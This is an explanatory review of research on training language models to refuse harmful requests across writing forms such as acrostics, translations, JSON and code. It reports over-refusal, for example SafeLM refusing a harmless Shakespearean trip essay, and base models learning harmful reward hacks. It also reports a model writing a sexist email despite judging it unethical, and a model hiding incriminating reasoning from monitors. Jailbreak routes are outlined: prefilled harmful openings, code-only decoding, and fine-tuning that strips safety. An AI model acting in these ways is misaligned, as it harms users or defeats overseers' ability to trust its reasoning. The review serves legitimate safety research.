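Suppose two tasks differ by 0.1, and the best controllers for them differ by 0.2 when safety is ignored and by 1.0 when it counts. The ratio of controller difference to task difference is then 2 without safety and 10 with it. A learner that reused the first task's controller for the second would make an error five times as large when safety counts.

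Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the constant with safety is at least some multiple of the constant without it. The multiple can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be less than 1, and then the theorem does not show that safety is harder. In their simulations, the constant was always larger with safety.

In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, learned to copy GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks such as creating an account. One copy learned from GPT-5.2 with safety rules in its prompt, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and the other learned from GPT-5.2 without the rules. The copying errors were similar on tasks from training, at 16.5 with the rules and 15.8 without, but on new tasks they were 25.9 and 16.9. The gap was much larger for a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid certain regions. Its error on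 new destinations was 144.7 when it copied a safe pilot and 24.8 when it copied an unsafe one, although both errors were below 1 on the destinations from training.

These errors measure distance from the teacher's actions, not harm, so a model that gave a warning in the wrong place would count as wrong even if the user saw it. The tasks also involved taking actions rather than writing, but a parallel with writing is plausible. "Write an acrostic about my neighbour" and "write an acrostic threatening my neighbour" differ by one word and require the same skill of fitting lines to letters, but the right responses are quite different.

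Refusals learned in plain text reduced harmful tool calls in some models. Slutzky and colleagues' suggestion that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough therefore seems too strong as a conclusion about chatbots. But safe behaviour does not spread reliably enough for a developer to train without the forms that users will ask for.

### Matching safety examples to the style of the data

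SafeStyle, a method from Xiao and colleagues, adds safety examples in the styles that a model is about to learn. It addresses their finding that training on harmless lists or poems makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests in the same style. It has three steps:

1. Find the styles in the new training data. If every instruction asks for a list, this is trivial. For mixed data, GPT-4o extracts the style phrases, and the developer samples ten two-word sequences from them according to how common they are.
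2. Take 50 safety examples, each a harmful request with a safe answer, and rewrite the requests in those styles.
3. Train the model on the new data and the rewritten examples together.

Suppose a cinema wants to train its chatbot on 10,000 requests such as "Create a list of films for a rainy day". Its safety examples include the question "How does the film end?", answered with a polite refusal. SafeStyle would reword the question as something like "Create a list of the film's final twists" and keep the refusal.

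Xiao and colleagues chose the number 50 by experiment. Adding more list-style safety examples reduced harmful responses further but made the model worse at writing lists. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless lists, safety examples in their original wording also helped, but only list-style examples fully preserved the model's safety. The difference was larger for poems.

They then compared SafeStyle with five other defences. The table shows the percentage-point change in the harmful response rate on poem requests after training on 10,000 harmless ones.

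| Defence | What it does | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trains on the poems alone | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| Unchanged examples | Adds safety examples in their original wording | +8.0 | +16.6 | +19.4 |
| Paraphrased examples | Rewrites safety examples to imitate the new data | +6.6 | +22.4 | +14.8 |
| Safety prompt | Adds a safety instruction only when people use the model | +22.7 | +11.2 | +2.1 |
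| Frozen layers | Leaves the layers most relevant to safety untrained | +26.8 | +25.3 | +28.3 |
| Constrained opening | Limits how far training can change the first few tokens of an answer | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| SafeStyle | Adds safety examples rewritten as poem requests | −5.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

SafeStyle was the only defence that prevented any rise in harmful responses in all three models, but the constrained opening came close. They differed more in styles where a model was already unsafe. Constraining the opening keeps a model near its original behaviour, so it cannot correct existing faults. On requests for Shakespearean English, SafeStyle lowered Qwen's harmful response rate by 50.5 points and Llama's by 34.0, while the constrained opening changed each by half a point or less. Llama also learned less with the constrained opening. Its win rate on harmless poems (how often a judge preferred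 its answer to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length) rose by 12.2 points, compared with 16.6 with SafeStyle.

For Gemma trained on code, the safety prompt lowered the rate more than SafeStyle did, by 4.0 points compared with 3.0. SafeStyle's advantage was smaller on realistic data. After training on Dolly-15K, a public set of mixed instructions, unchanged safety examples lowered the three models' rates by 1.0, 3.7 and 5.2 points, and SafeStyle lowered them by 1.9, 4.5 and 5.8. Most of the benefit there came from including safety examples at all. Matching made more difference on Alpaca-52K, another public set, where Qwen's rate rose by 4.0 points with unchanged examples and fell by 1.8 with SafeStyle.

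The win rates would show whether a model refused ordinary requests, but not whether it refused harmless requests that look harmful. The experiments also started from models that already had safety training, so they show how to preserve refusals but not how to train a model to refuse in the first place.

SafeStyle could probably be extended to acrostics without much trouble. Extending it to translation is harder, because a model should translate a threat for the person who received it. Fifty examples of refusing to translate threats could easily teach the model to refuse that person too, unless the training set also included threats it should translate.

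### When safety lies in the opening words

The constrained opening comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argued that the safety training of the time mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe just because it has learned to begin answers with a refusal.

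The probability of a harmful answer shows why this is fragile:

- P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer drops from 0.45 to 0.0009. But if anything causes the answer to begin with that token, the rest still follows with a probability of 0.9.

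Rules about form often determine how an answer begins. A JSON object starts with a curly bracket, and an acrostic on SUN starts with S. If a model's refusals depend on beginning with "I cannot", such rules could stop it from refusing, though Qi and colleagues did not test any rules of this kind.

Their remedy was to train on examples that contain a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. For the cinema chatbot, an example might read "In the last scene, the detective discovers that I can't reveal the ending." Human trainers would be unlikely to write this sentence because it is incoherent.

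Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model had to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own original answers to preserve its other abilities. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 51.5% of tests before this training and 2.9% afterwards. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the protection.

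*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the shallowness: once a refusal has begun, a model can already predict the rest of it from ordinary language, so training has little left to change. The usual training loss for a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.1 and a later word has a probability of 0.99, their losses are about 2.3 and 0.01, so nearly all the learning happens at the start. Training examples that switch to a refusal midway probably work because the model does not expect a refusal there.

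*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also treats the problem as unfinished training. Its method for restoring safety after fine-tuning did better than earlier ones, but 44.5% of tests that supplied the start of a harmful answer still produced harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's own assessment of harm persists far into an answer. The researchers could read it clearly by inserting the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. This agrees with HARC, which measured the harm signal returning during answers, and it suggests that the link from the assessment to a refusal is shallow, rather than the assessment itself.

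For constrained writing, training examples of refusals partway through a response would be most useful when the harm develops as the model writes. If a poem starts to turn cruel at the fifth line, the model could stop, but it would often be better to finish the poem kindly. Nobody seems to have trained models to do this.

### When only code may come out

Some formats leave no room for a refusal in prose. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models produce harmful programs more often when decoding software lets them write only code. The paper's defence, CodeShield, trains a model to prefer three kinds of answer to a harmful request in this order:

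- refusal in plain language > harmless code > harmful code.

If the software allows prose, the model should refuse. If it allows only code, the best remaining answer is harmless code.

The researchers prepared 2,000 harmful coding requests, each with a refusal, a harmful program and five harmless snippets drawn at random from a public collection. They ranked each snippet below the refusal and above the harmful program, which gave 2,000 × 5 × 2 = 20,000 comparisons. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. They also trained it on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve its skill.

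The harmless code snippets are unrelated to the request. The researchers vary them deliberately, because a model that learned one stock reply would have no alternative if the required format excluded it. To isolate the snippets' effect, they also train a model on only the refusals and harmful programs.

Unrelated code is safe but confusing, because someone who asked for one program and received another without explanation might not realise that the model had declined. CodeShield tests usefulness with ordinary programming problems, so its results would not show whether the model had started giving irrelevant code to people doing legitimate security work.

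A developer who controls the format can more simply include a way to decline, such as an "unable to help" field in the JSON. Acrostics need neither solution, since usually no software prevents the model from answering in prose. The same order of preference would still suit them well, with a harmless acrostic as the middle option. But the harmless acrostic should come first if it would meet the request, as it would if the user had specified only the letters.

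### Scoring form and harm together

A developer who uses reinforcement learning must decide how to combine a score for form with one for harm. Suppose a user asks for an acrostic on a colleague's name. One draft spells the name correctly but mocks her, and scores 1.0 for form and 0.6 for harm. Another is friendly but gets some letters wrong, and scores 0.6 for form and 0 for harm. A third is a refusal in prose. The table compares two ways to calculate the reward.

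| Draft | Form | Harm | Form − 0.5 × harm | Form, or 0 if harm is above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking acrostic | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Friendly acrostic | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal in prose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, the mocking draft scores 0.7 and the friendly draft 0.6, because perfect spelling outweighs the harm. Training then makes mockery more likely. With the cut-off, correct spelling can't make up for harm, so the friendly draft wins.

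In this case, raising the weight above 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, would also give the friendly draft the higher reward. But the weight would have to be 5 to guarantee that no draft with a harm score above 0.2 gets a positive reward. An innocent poem that the harm classifier wrongly scored at 0.1 would then lose half a point, and classifiers often make such errors.

With the cut-off, a draft that scores 0.19 for harm keeps its full reward and one that scores 0.21 gets nothing, so a small scoring error near the limit can decide the whole reward. The cut-off also gives the refusal and the mocking acrostic the same reward of 0, so if every draft is either harmful or a refusal, training won't favour the refusals. The developer could give a refusal 0.3 when the request leaves no harmless way to comply. But if every refusal earned 0.3, the model would learn to refuse any harmless acrostic it was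 likely to spell badly.

Rewards can reinforce only what a model writes. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that earlier safety training can act as a buffer, because there are few harmful drafts to reinforce if the model rarely writes them. In one test environment, two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned harmful ways to earn reward, while chat models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. The direction of the effect depended on the environment's design, so the buffer is not dependable.

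The same limit applies to good behaviour. If a model never writes a friendly acrostic when asked for a cruel one, no reward can make it do so more often. Developers would probably need to show it some examples before starting reinforcement learning.

### Treating safety as a limit

A more flexible alternative is to train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a set limit. During training, the software raises the weight on harm when average harm exceeds the limit and lowers the weight when harm is well below the limit. The developer chooses the acceptable level of harm instead of guessing the right weight.

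Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, apply this idea to system prompts. A judge model gives each draft one score for following the system prompt and another for helping the user. Training maximises the second while keeping the average of the first at 0.7 or more. After each step, it updates the weight λ on system-prompt compliance:

- new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (0.7 − average compliance), where η sets the speed of adjustment.

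If λ is 1, η is 0.5 and average compliance is 0.6, λ rises to 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. If compliance then climbs to 0.8, λ falls back to 1.

Chen and colleagues trained five small models on 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts. In half of the pairs, the two prompts conflicted. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's scores on conflicting pairs that were not in its training data.

| Training | Follows the system prompt | Helps the user |
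|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Copying good answers | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Reward for the system prompt only | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Reward for the user only | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Rewarding one goal worsened performance on the other. HIPO reached its limit and still helped the user much more than the original model. Four of the five models reached 0.70 on conflicting pairs, and the fifth reached 0.68.

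Chen and colleagues did not train on a safety dataset, but they also tested Qwen3-1.7B on harmful requests with a safety-oriented system prompt. On the WildJailbreak test set, the original model had a harmful response rate of 30.6% and an over-refusal rate of 7.6%. The version trained to copy good answers was worse on both, at 32.5% and 28.1%. The HIPO version had a harmful response rate of 22.6% and an over-refusal rate of 8.6%. On a set of plainly worded harmful requests, copying did slightly better than HIPO, with 5.3% harmful responses against 6.6%. HIPO's main advantage is therefore that it added only one percentage point of over-refusal.

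HIPO limits how much a model disobeys its system prompt, rather than how much harm it does. If the system prompt sets a rule about form, HIPO would train the model to put that rule ahead of the user's request, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious system prompt could exploit the same obedience. A developer who wanted to protect harm judgments would have to limit a harm score directly. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes Safe-RLHF, an existing approach that does this. It also notes that a model can break its limits during training even if it meets them by the end, which matters if anyone tests or releases an intermediate version.

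### One limit for every example

An average can hide the failures that unusual forms may cause. Suppose a developer requires an average refusal probability of at least 0.90 on harmful requests. A model refuses each of nine plainly worded requests with probability 0.99, but refuses a request for a harmful acrostic with probability only 0.10. The average is (9 × 0.99 + 0.10) ÷ 10 = 0.901, so the model passes and the requirement no longer creates pressure to improve.

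*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead sets a limit for each training example. The probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe one. Within those limits, the model should stay as close as possible to a helpful reference model. Each example has its own weight, which grows as long as the model violates that example's limit. The acrostic's weight would therefore keep rising after the model had met the limits for the nine questions.

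The experiments used Llama-7B, an early and fairly small model. When trained with a limit for each example, the model refused every unsafe prompt in a held-out set, and its win rate on harmless instructions fell by 5%. Training with an average limit, or with other standard methods, reduced the win rate by 9% at the same refusal rate. Individual limits helped most in the worst cases. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09 with individual limits and 0.31 with an average limit. The model was not completely safe on a second set of harmful prompts, where a classifier judged 96% of its answers harmless.

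Strict individual limits make labelling errors more damaging. If someone mislabels a moderator's translation request as unsafe, the weight on that example will keep growing until the model refuses it. Hounie and colleagues offer a relaxed version that lets the model exceed some limits but penalizes it for doing so. Models trained this way recovered some of the lost helpfulness but refused fewer unsafe prompts.

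The cap on refusing safe prompts directly guards against over-refusal, but the safe prompts came from an ordinary instruction set. A model could stay under the cap on these prompts and still refuse a harmless request that contains an alarming word.

Individual limits apply only to examples in the training set. If the training set contains no acrostics, no weight will rise when the model writes a harmful one. A developer would need harmful and harmless requests in each important form, and would need to hold some forms out of training to test whether the model's learning generalizes.

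## Can training act on internal signals or on the finished answer?

Developers cannot prepare training examples in every form users will invent. Training could instead target something that different tasks share, such as the model's internal harm signal, its finished answer, or a judgment it writes before answering.

### Raising harm and refusal together

The HARC study found that a misleading frame could leave a model's harm signal high and its refusal signal low. Chua and colleagues therefore train models so that both signals rise on harmful requests. They measure each signal as the cosine between the model's activation and the direction for harm or refusal, and add up two penalties:

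- harmful request: loss = max(0, 0.5 − harm cosine) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal cosine)
- harmless request: loss = max(0, harm cosine) + max(0, refusal cosine)

Each penalty is a hinge loss, which is zero on one side of a limit and grows steadily on the other. Suppose someone asks the cinema chatbot for an acrostic that gives away a film's ending, and the cosines are 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal. The harm signal is above the limit of 0.5, so it adds nothing to the loss. The refusal signal is 0.4 below the limit, so the loss is 0.4 and training pushes that signal up. If a request for an acrostic about popcorn has cosines of −0.1 for harm and 0.05 for refusal, the loss is 0.05 and training pushes the refusal signal slightly down.

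HARC applies the same penalties during the answer, using activations averaged over the first 32 tokens. If those activations have cosines of 0.7 for harm and 0.3 for refusal, the film acrostic adds another 0.2 to the total penalty. In principle, these later penalties matter most when a request looks innocent and the harm appears only as the model writes.

Changing activations could damage the model's other abilities, so another term penalises changes to its answers to harmless requests. This term is the KL divergence, which compares the original model's probability for each possible next token, p, with the new model's, q:

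- KL = the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q).

If the original model gives "the" and "a" a probability of 0.5 each, and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.02. HARC multiplies this by 10, so a modest change in ordinary wording adds 0.2 to the loss, as much as the missing refusal signal adds during the answer. A final term trains the model to write explicit refusals to harmful requests.

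Chua and colleagues tested HARC on four sets of prompts designed to get round refusals. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and they rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. The table compares HARC with two alternatives. The first is trained on the same data without the hinge losses or the KL term. The second, RepBend, changes the model's activations more broadly. Over-refusal is the share of 250 safe XSTest prompts that the model refused.

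| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, harm score | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Qwen-2.5-7B, harm score | Qwen-2.5-7B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Same data only | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

HARC lowered the average harm score by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Because these are averages, harmful answers did not necessarily become rarer by the same factors. On the judge's original scale, Llama's average fell from about 2.7 to 1.4. The over-refusal columns are essential because, with RepBend, Qwen got its excellent harm score by refusing every safe prompt.

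Over-refusal didn't stay as low in larger models. HARC raised it from 4.8% to 6.5% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.4% to 3.5% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. On a second test, CoCoNot, the same Qwen model's rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

### Does the signal during the answer help?

Training on the answer as well as the prompt seems the most promising part of HARC for constrained writing, but the evidence is thin. On three of the four sets of prompts, Llama's harm score was 0.120 both with the full method and with the hinge loss on the prompt alone. Qwen's was higher with the full method (0.173) than with the prompt alone (0.147). Adding the answer reduced over-refusal from 3.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 5.7% to 2.6% in Qwen. But every test prompt contained a harmful request, so the comparison cannot show whether the method helps when the harm first appears in the answer.

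HARC also lowered Llama's score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on prompts that disguised a request in a technical form. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss having almost no effect when an activation is at right angles to both directions. That explanation seems wrong, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles. A more likely reason is that the training data did not include these prompts, so the loss never acted on them. If so, HARC still depends partly on which forms the training data covers. However, the other test prompts were not in the data either, and their scores fell much further.

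Translation raises a different problem, because a model translating a threat for the person who received it should detect the harm without refusing. HARC trains the model to raise both its harm and refusal signals whenever a request counts as harmful, so it could remove the separation this task needs. XSTest would not detect the problem because its safe prompts only sound harmful.

The method suits developers better than it suits people who publish open weights, because someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

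### Rewarding the safest useful answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training scores the model's output rather than judging whether the request should be refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this might help. OpenAI's o3 fully answered one request for technical details about igniting a fireworks compound but refused a differently worded request for the same details, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

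During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the safety of each final answer, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1:

- reward = h × s.

An answer that follows OpenAI's content policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a mild violation falls in between. An answer can be helpful by doing the task or by supporting the user in another way, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. A refusal that does both can therefore score much higher than a bare one.

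Unlike a weighted sum, the product gives any answer with s = 0 a score of zero, however helpful it is. An answer with a mild violation can still outscore a safer one. For example, an answer with h = 1.0 and s = 0.8 scores 0.8, more than a perfectly safe answer with h = 0.7.

Yuan and colleagues first compared two models that were built like OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. The model trained on safe completions was safer than the other on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

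That last result is partly due to how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3, so a model trained to add alternatives to its refusals should gain a point or more. The higher score does not mean the model gave malicious users more of what they asked for.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The second comparison in the table is between GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, and o3, which had refusal training. Each helpfulness figure is the share of comparisons in which reviewers found that model's answer more helpful. Ties are left out of both figures.

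| Comparison | Training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe completion (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is better evidence about the method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. The automatic grader measured larger safety gains for GPT-5, at 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

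The remaining failures also became less serious. Human reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the controlled comparison. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the grader put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers in the two most harmful of four classes, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A harmful response rate would not show this improvement, because it counts every unsafe answer equally.

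### Why word lists suit this reward better than translations

None of these comparisons tested constrained writing on its own, but we can make a prediction from the reward. The scores below are invented. The first three drafts respond to a request for two sentences containing "neighbour", "ladder" and "window". The other drafts respond to a request to translate a threatening letter, first under a policy that forbids the translation and then under one that allows it.

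| Task | Draft | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Advice on burglary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Word list | A neighbour cleans a window | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Word list | Refusal with other words suggested | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Translation, forbidden | Exact translation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation, forbidden | Softened translation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Translation, forbidden | Refusal that describes the letter | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
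| Translation, allowed | Exact translation | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

With the word list, the harmless answer meets the whole request, so it earns more reward than either the burglary advice or the refusal. The model doesn't have to guess why the user chose those words. With the forbidden translation, a softened version earns the most reward, but it could mislead a person who needs to know that the letter is a threat. To prevent this, an unfaithful translation would need a helpfulness score low enough that an honest refusal earns more reward.

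If the policy allows the translation and the safety scorer applies the policy correctly, the exact version scores higher and the problem disappears. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains evidence that applying the policy correctly is difficult. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of how often answers to difficult prompts about hate avoid disallowed content, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies permit. If a scorer also marked these translations as violations during training, it would teach the model to refuse or soften translations that OpenAI wants it to produce.

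GPT-5's readiness to describe pictures of harmful text, which Ren and colleagues measured, fits a policy that allows such tasks.

### Results from newer models

OpenAI now reports a "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety tests. The measure's name is slightly misleading because it records whether an answer breaks the safety policies. A bare refusal would pass, even though safe-completion training tries to replace such refusals with more useful answers.

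OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely and, on a separate measure, refused harmless ones less often. Safe-completion training aims for both, but OpenAI also changed the pre-training data, the grading of answers and the training against adversarial prompts, so we can't tell from these results how much safe-completion training contributed.

Judging answers to both harmful and harmless requests during training doesn't guarantee improvement on both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers scored its answers with a judge that considers whether the task is harmful. During reinforcement learning, the model they used to teach safe behaviour improved its refusal of harmful requests by a relative 8.3%, but its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage reversed much of this, lowering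 refusal by 4.4% and raising compliance by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the previous stage, refusal rose by about 3.5% overall and compliance fell by about 1.6%.

Larger models may make the distinction more easily. In early experiments with the same data and method, increasing that teaching model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% but worsened performance on harmful requests by 3.1%.

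### Writing a judgment before the answer

A model could also assess the request in words before it starts writing in the required form. OpenAI's safe-completion training starts by teaching a model to reason about a request before answering. Developers show a reasoning model the safety policy for a type of request, record its reasoning and answers, and discard unsafe examples. They then train a new model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. The new model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal that offers alternatives.

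*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version on open models. The researchers started from the finding that reasoning models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to, yet complied with most of them. They attribute this to the order of the reasoning. Training on maths and code teaches a model to restate the problem and then solve it, without first deciding whether to solve it.

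Their method, AltTrain, adds that step. Each training example first restates the request, then says in one sentence whether it is harmful and why. If the request is harmful, the reasoning ends by stating that no further consideration is necessary, and otherwise it continues to a solution. The training set has only 1,000 examples, about 900 with harmful requests and 100 with harmless ones, and training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one GPU.

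The table shows results before and after training for five small versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Harmful compliance is an average over six sets of prompts, and the last column averages results from four maths and coding tests.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 69.8% → 4.5% | 2.0% → 69.6% | 36.1% → 36.3% |
| R1-7B | 82.2% → 14.3% | 0.0% → 31.6% | 72.6% → 69.5% |
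| R1-8B | 83.5% → 4.8% | 0.4% → 14.0% | 58.1% → 59.8% |
| R1-14B | 78.8% → 6.4% | 0.8% → 20.8% | 74.4% → 74.6% |
| R1-32B | 82.5% → 3.7% | 0.0% → 11.2% | 76.0% → 78.0% |

Safety improved greatly and maths and coding performance fell slightly, but over-refusal rose in every model. More data mostly fixed this in the two models where the researchers tried it. With 3,000 examples, over-refusal was 2.4% in both the 7B and 8B versions, and harmful compliance was 10.4% in the 7B and 4.7% in the 8B.

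However, the results depend heavily on the mixture of examples. With no harmless examples among the 1,000, the 7B and 8B models refused about 84% of safe prompts. With 500 harmless examples, they refused 2% or fewer of the safe prompts but complied with over 73% of harmful requests, nearly as many as before training. If the models had learned to judge harm accurately and act on that judgment, extra harmless examples shouldn't have undone so much of the benefit. Perhaps the long solutions in the harmless examples outweighed the short refusals during training.

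In and colleagues also tested removing only the assessment step. Harmful compliance in the 7B model rose from 14.3% to 31.5%, so the assessment helps. But 31.5% is still far below the original 82.2%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from training on examples of stopping. In both models, omitting the restatement of the problem lowered harmful compliance to under 2% without increasing over-refusal. The restatement improved maths and coding only in the 8B model.

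### When the model recognises harm and continues

Telling a model to assess whether a request is harmful is much less effective than training it to act on the assessment. When In and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, S1-3B, they prompted it to consider first whether an instruction was harmful and decline if it was. Asked for a sexist email about a colleague, the model reasoned that writing it would be unethical, but then wrote it because the user had requested it.

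Counting mentions of safety in a model's reasoning would record a success even when the model notices a harm and then ignores it. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is stricter, counting a sentence as safety-aware only if the model recognises the harmful intent in it and uses that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect the answer. The same rule would be useful for acrostics, where a model might remark that a poem is unkind and then return to counting lines.

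It would work less well for translation, since recognising a threat and then translating it can be correct. AltTrain has the same limitation, because its rule is to refuse whatever it assesses as harmful. Reasoning about a policy is more flexible, because the model could write that the letter contains a threat, that the policy allows translation of text the user supplies, and that the user seems to be the letter's recipient.

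In and colleagues tested summarising, and AltTrain preserved the ability well. But they used ordinary news articles, so the test doesn't show whether the model would or should summarise a harmful passage.

A later paper, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), tries to make the assessment less crude. It argues that giving the reasoning and the answer the same reward teaches a model to avoid risky thoughts altogether, so it may refuse when a safe and useful answer exists. Its method instead rewards the reasoning for exploring interpretations that matter to safety, including dangerous ones, and the final answer for being safe. Given "neighbour", "ladder" and "window", a model could then raise burglary in its reasoning, establish that nothing in the request requires it, and write about cleaning windows. The researchers report less over-refusal, but their model had only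 1.5 billion parameters.

The wording of refusals in the training data also seems to affect which requests a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") from the reasons that follow it. Models trained on the reasons alone still refused harmful requests, but they were less likely than models trained on both parts to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about blowing up balloons. The researchers found that the stock statement made models rely more on superficial cues. Reasons may also be easier than the stock statement to fit into constrained formats such as verse or JSON, though the study did not test this.

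*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) moves the reflection back to pre-training, before the model has learned to act as an assistant. On a test of harmful completions, an ordinary base model produced them in 9.89% of cases, and two versions trained with regular safety reflections did so in 2.92% and 1.01%. This setup is closer to a completion task than most safety research is. Refusal training cannot explain the lower rates, since the models had received none.

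Safety training at that stage can still produce strange refusals. Another model, SafeLM, refused to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, giving as its reason that the style was inappropriate. Neither the topic nor the style was harmful, so a refusal that comes with an explicit reason can still be misjudged.

Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to what a model has detected. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it does not show that Astra leaves its judgments out of its reasoning in ordinary writing tasks. It still gives developers a reason to check the answer as well as the reasoning.

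### Would a less eager model refuse more?

The model that wrote the sexist email seemed to put the user's request above its own judgment. If a general tendency to please users causes such failures, reducing it might improve refusals in every form of writing, even without training examples of those forms.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this idea on three Qwen3.5 base models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into many simpler features, to find the feature that differed most between flattering and independent answers to the same questions. They then trained the models on flattering answers while adding that feature. Because the feature was already present, the models had less need to learn flattery themselves. When the researchers removed it after training, the models were less sycophantic than models trained on the same answers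 without it.

Refusal did not reliably improve. In the largest model, the share of sycophantic answers was 53.5 percentage points lower, but refusal of 296 plainly worded harmful requests was only 1.7 points higher, or about five requests. In the smallest model, sycophancy was 43.0 points lower and refusal was 7.1 points lower. Adding random features sometimes improved refusal as much as adding the chosen one, so the largest model's small gain may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

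The results were better when the researchers added a sentence of praise, trust or disappointment urging the model to comply. In the largest model, ordinary training on flattering answers had lowered refusal of these requests by 27.7 points, and the altered training recovered 26.4 of those points. In the middle-sized model, it recovered more than half of the loss. These were selected versions, and some of the training recipes were exploratory, so a repeat of the experiment may not show a recovery of the same size.

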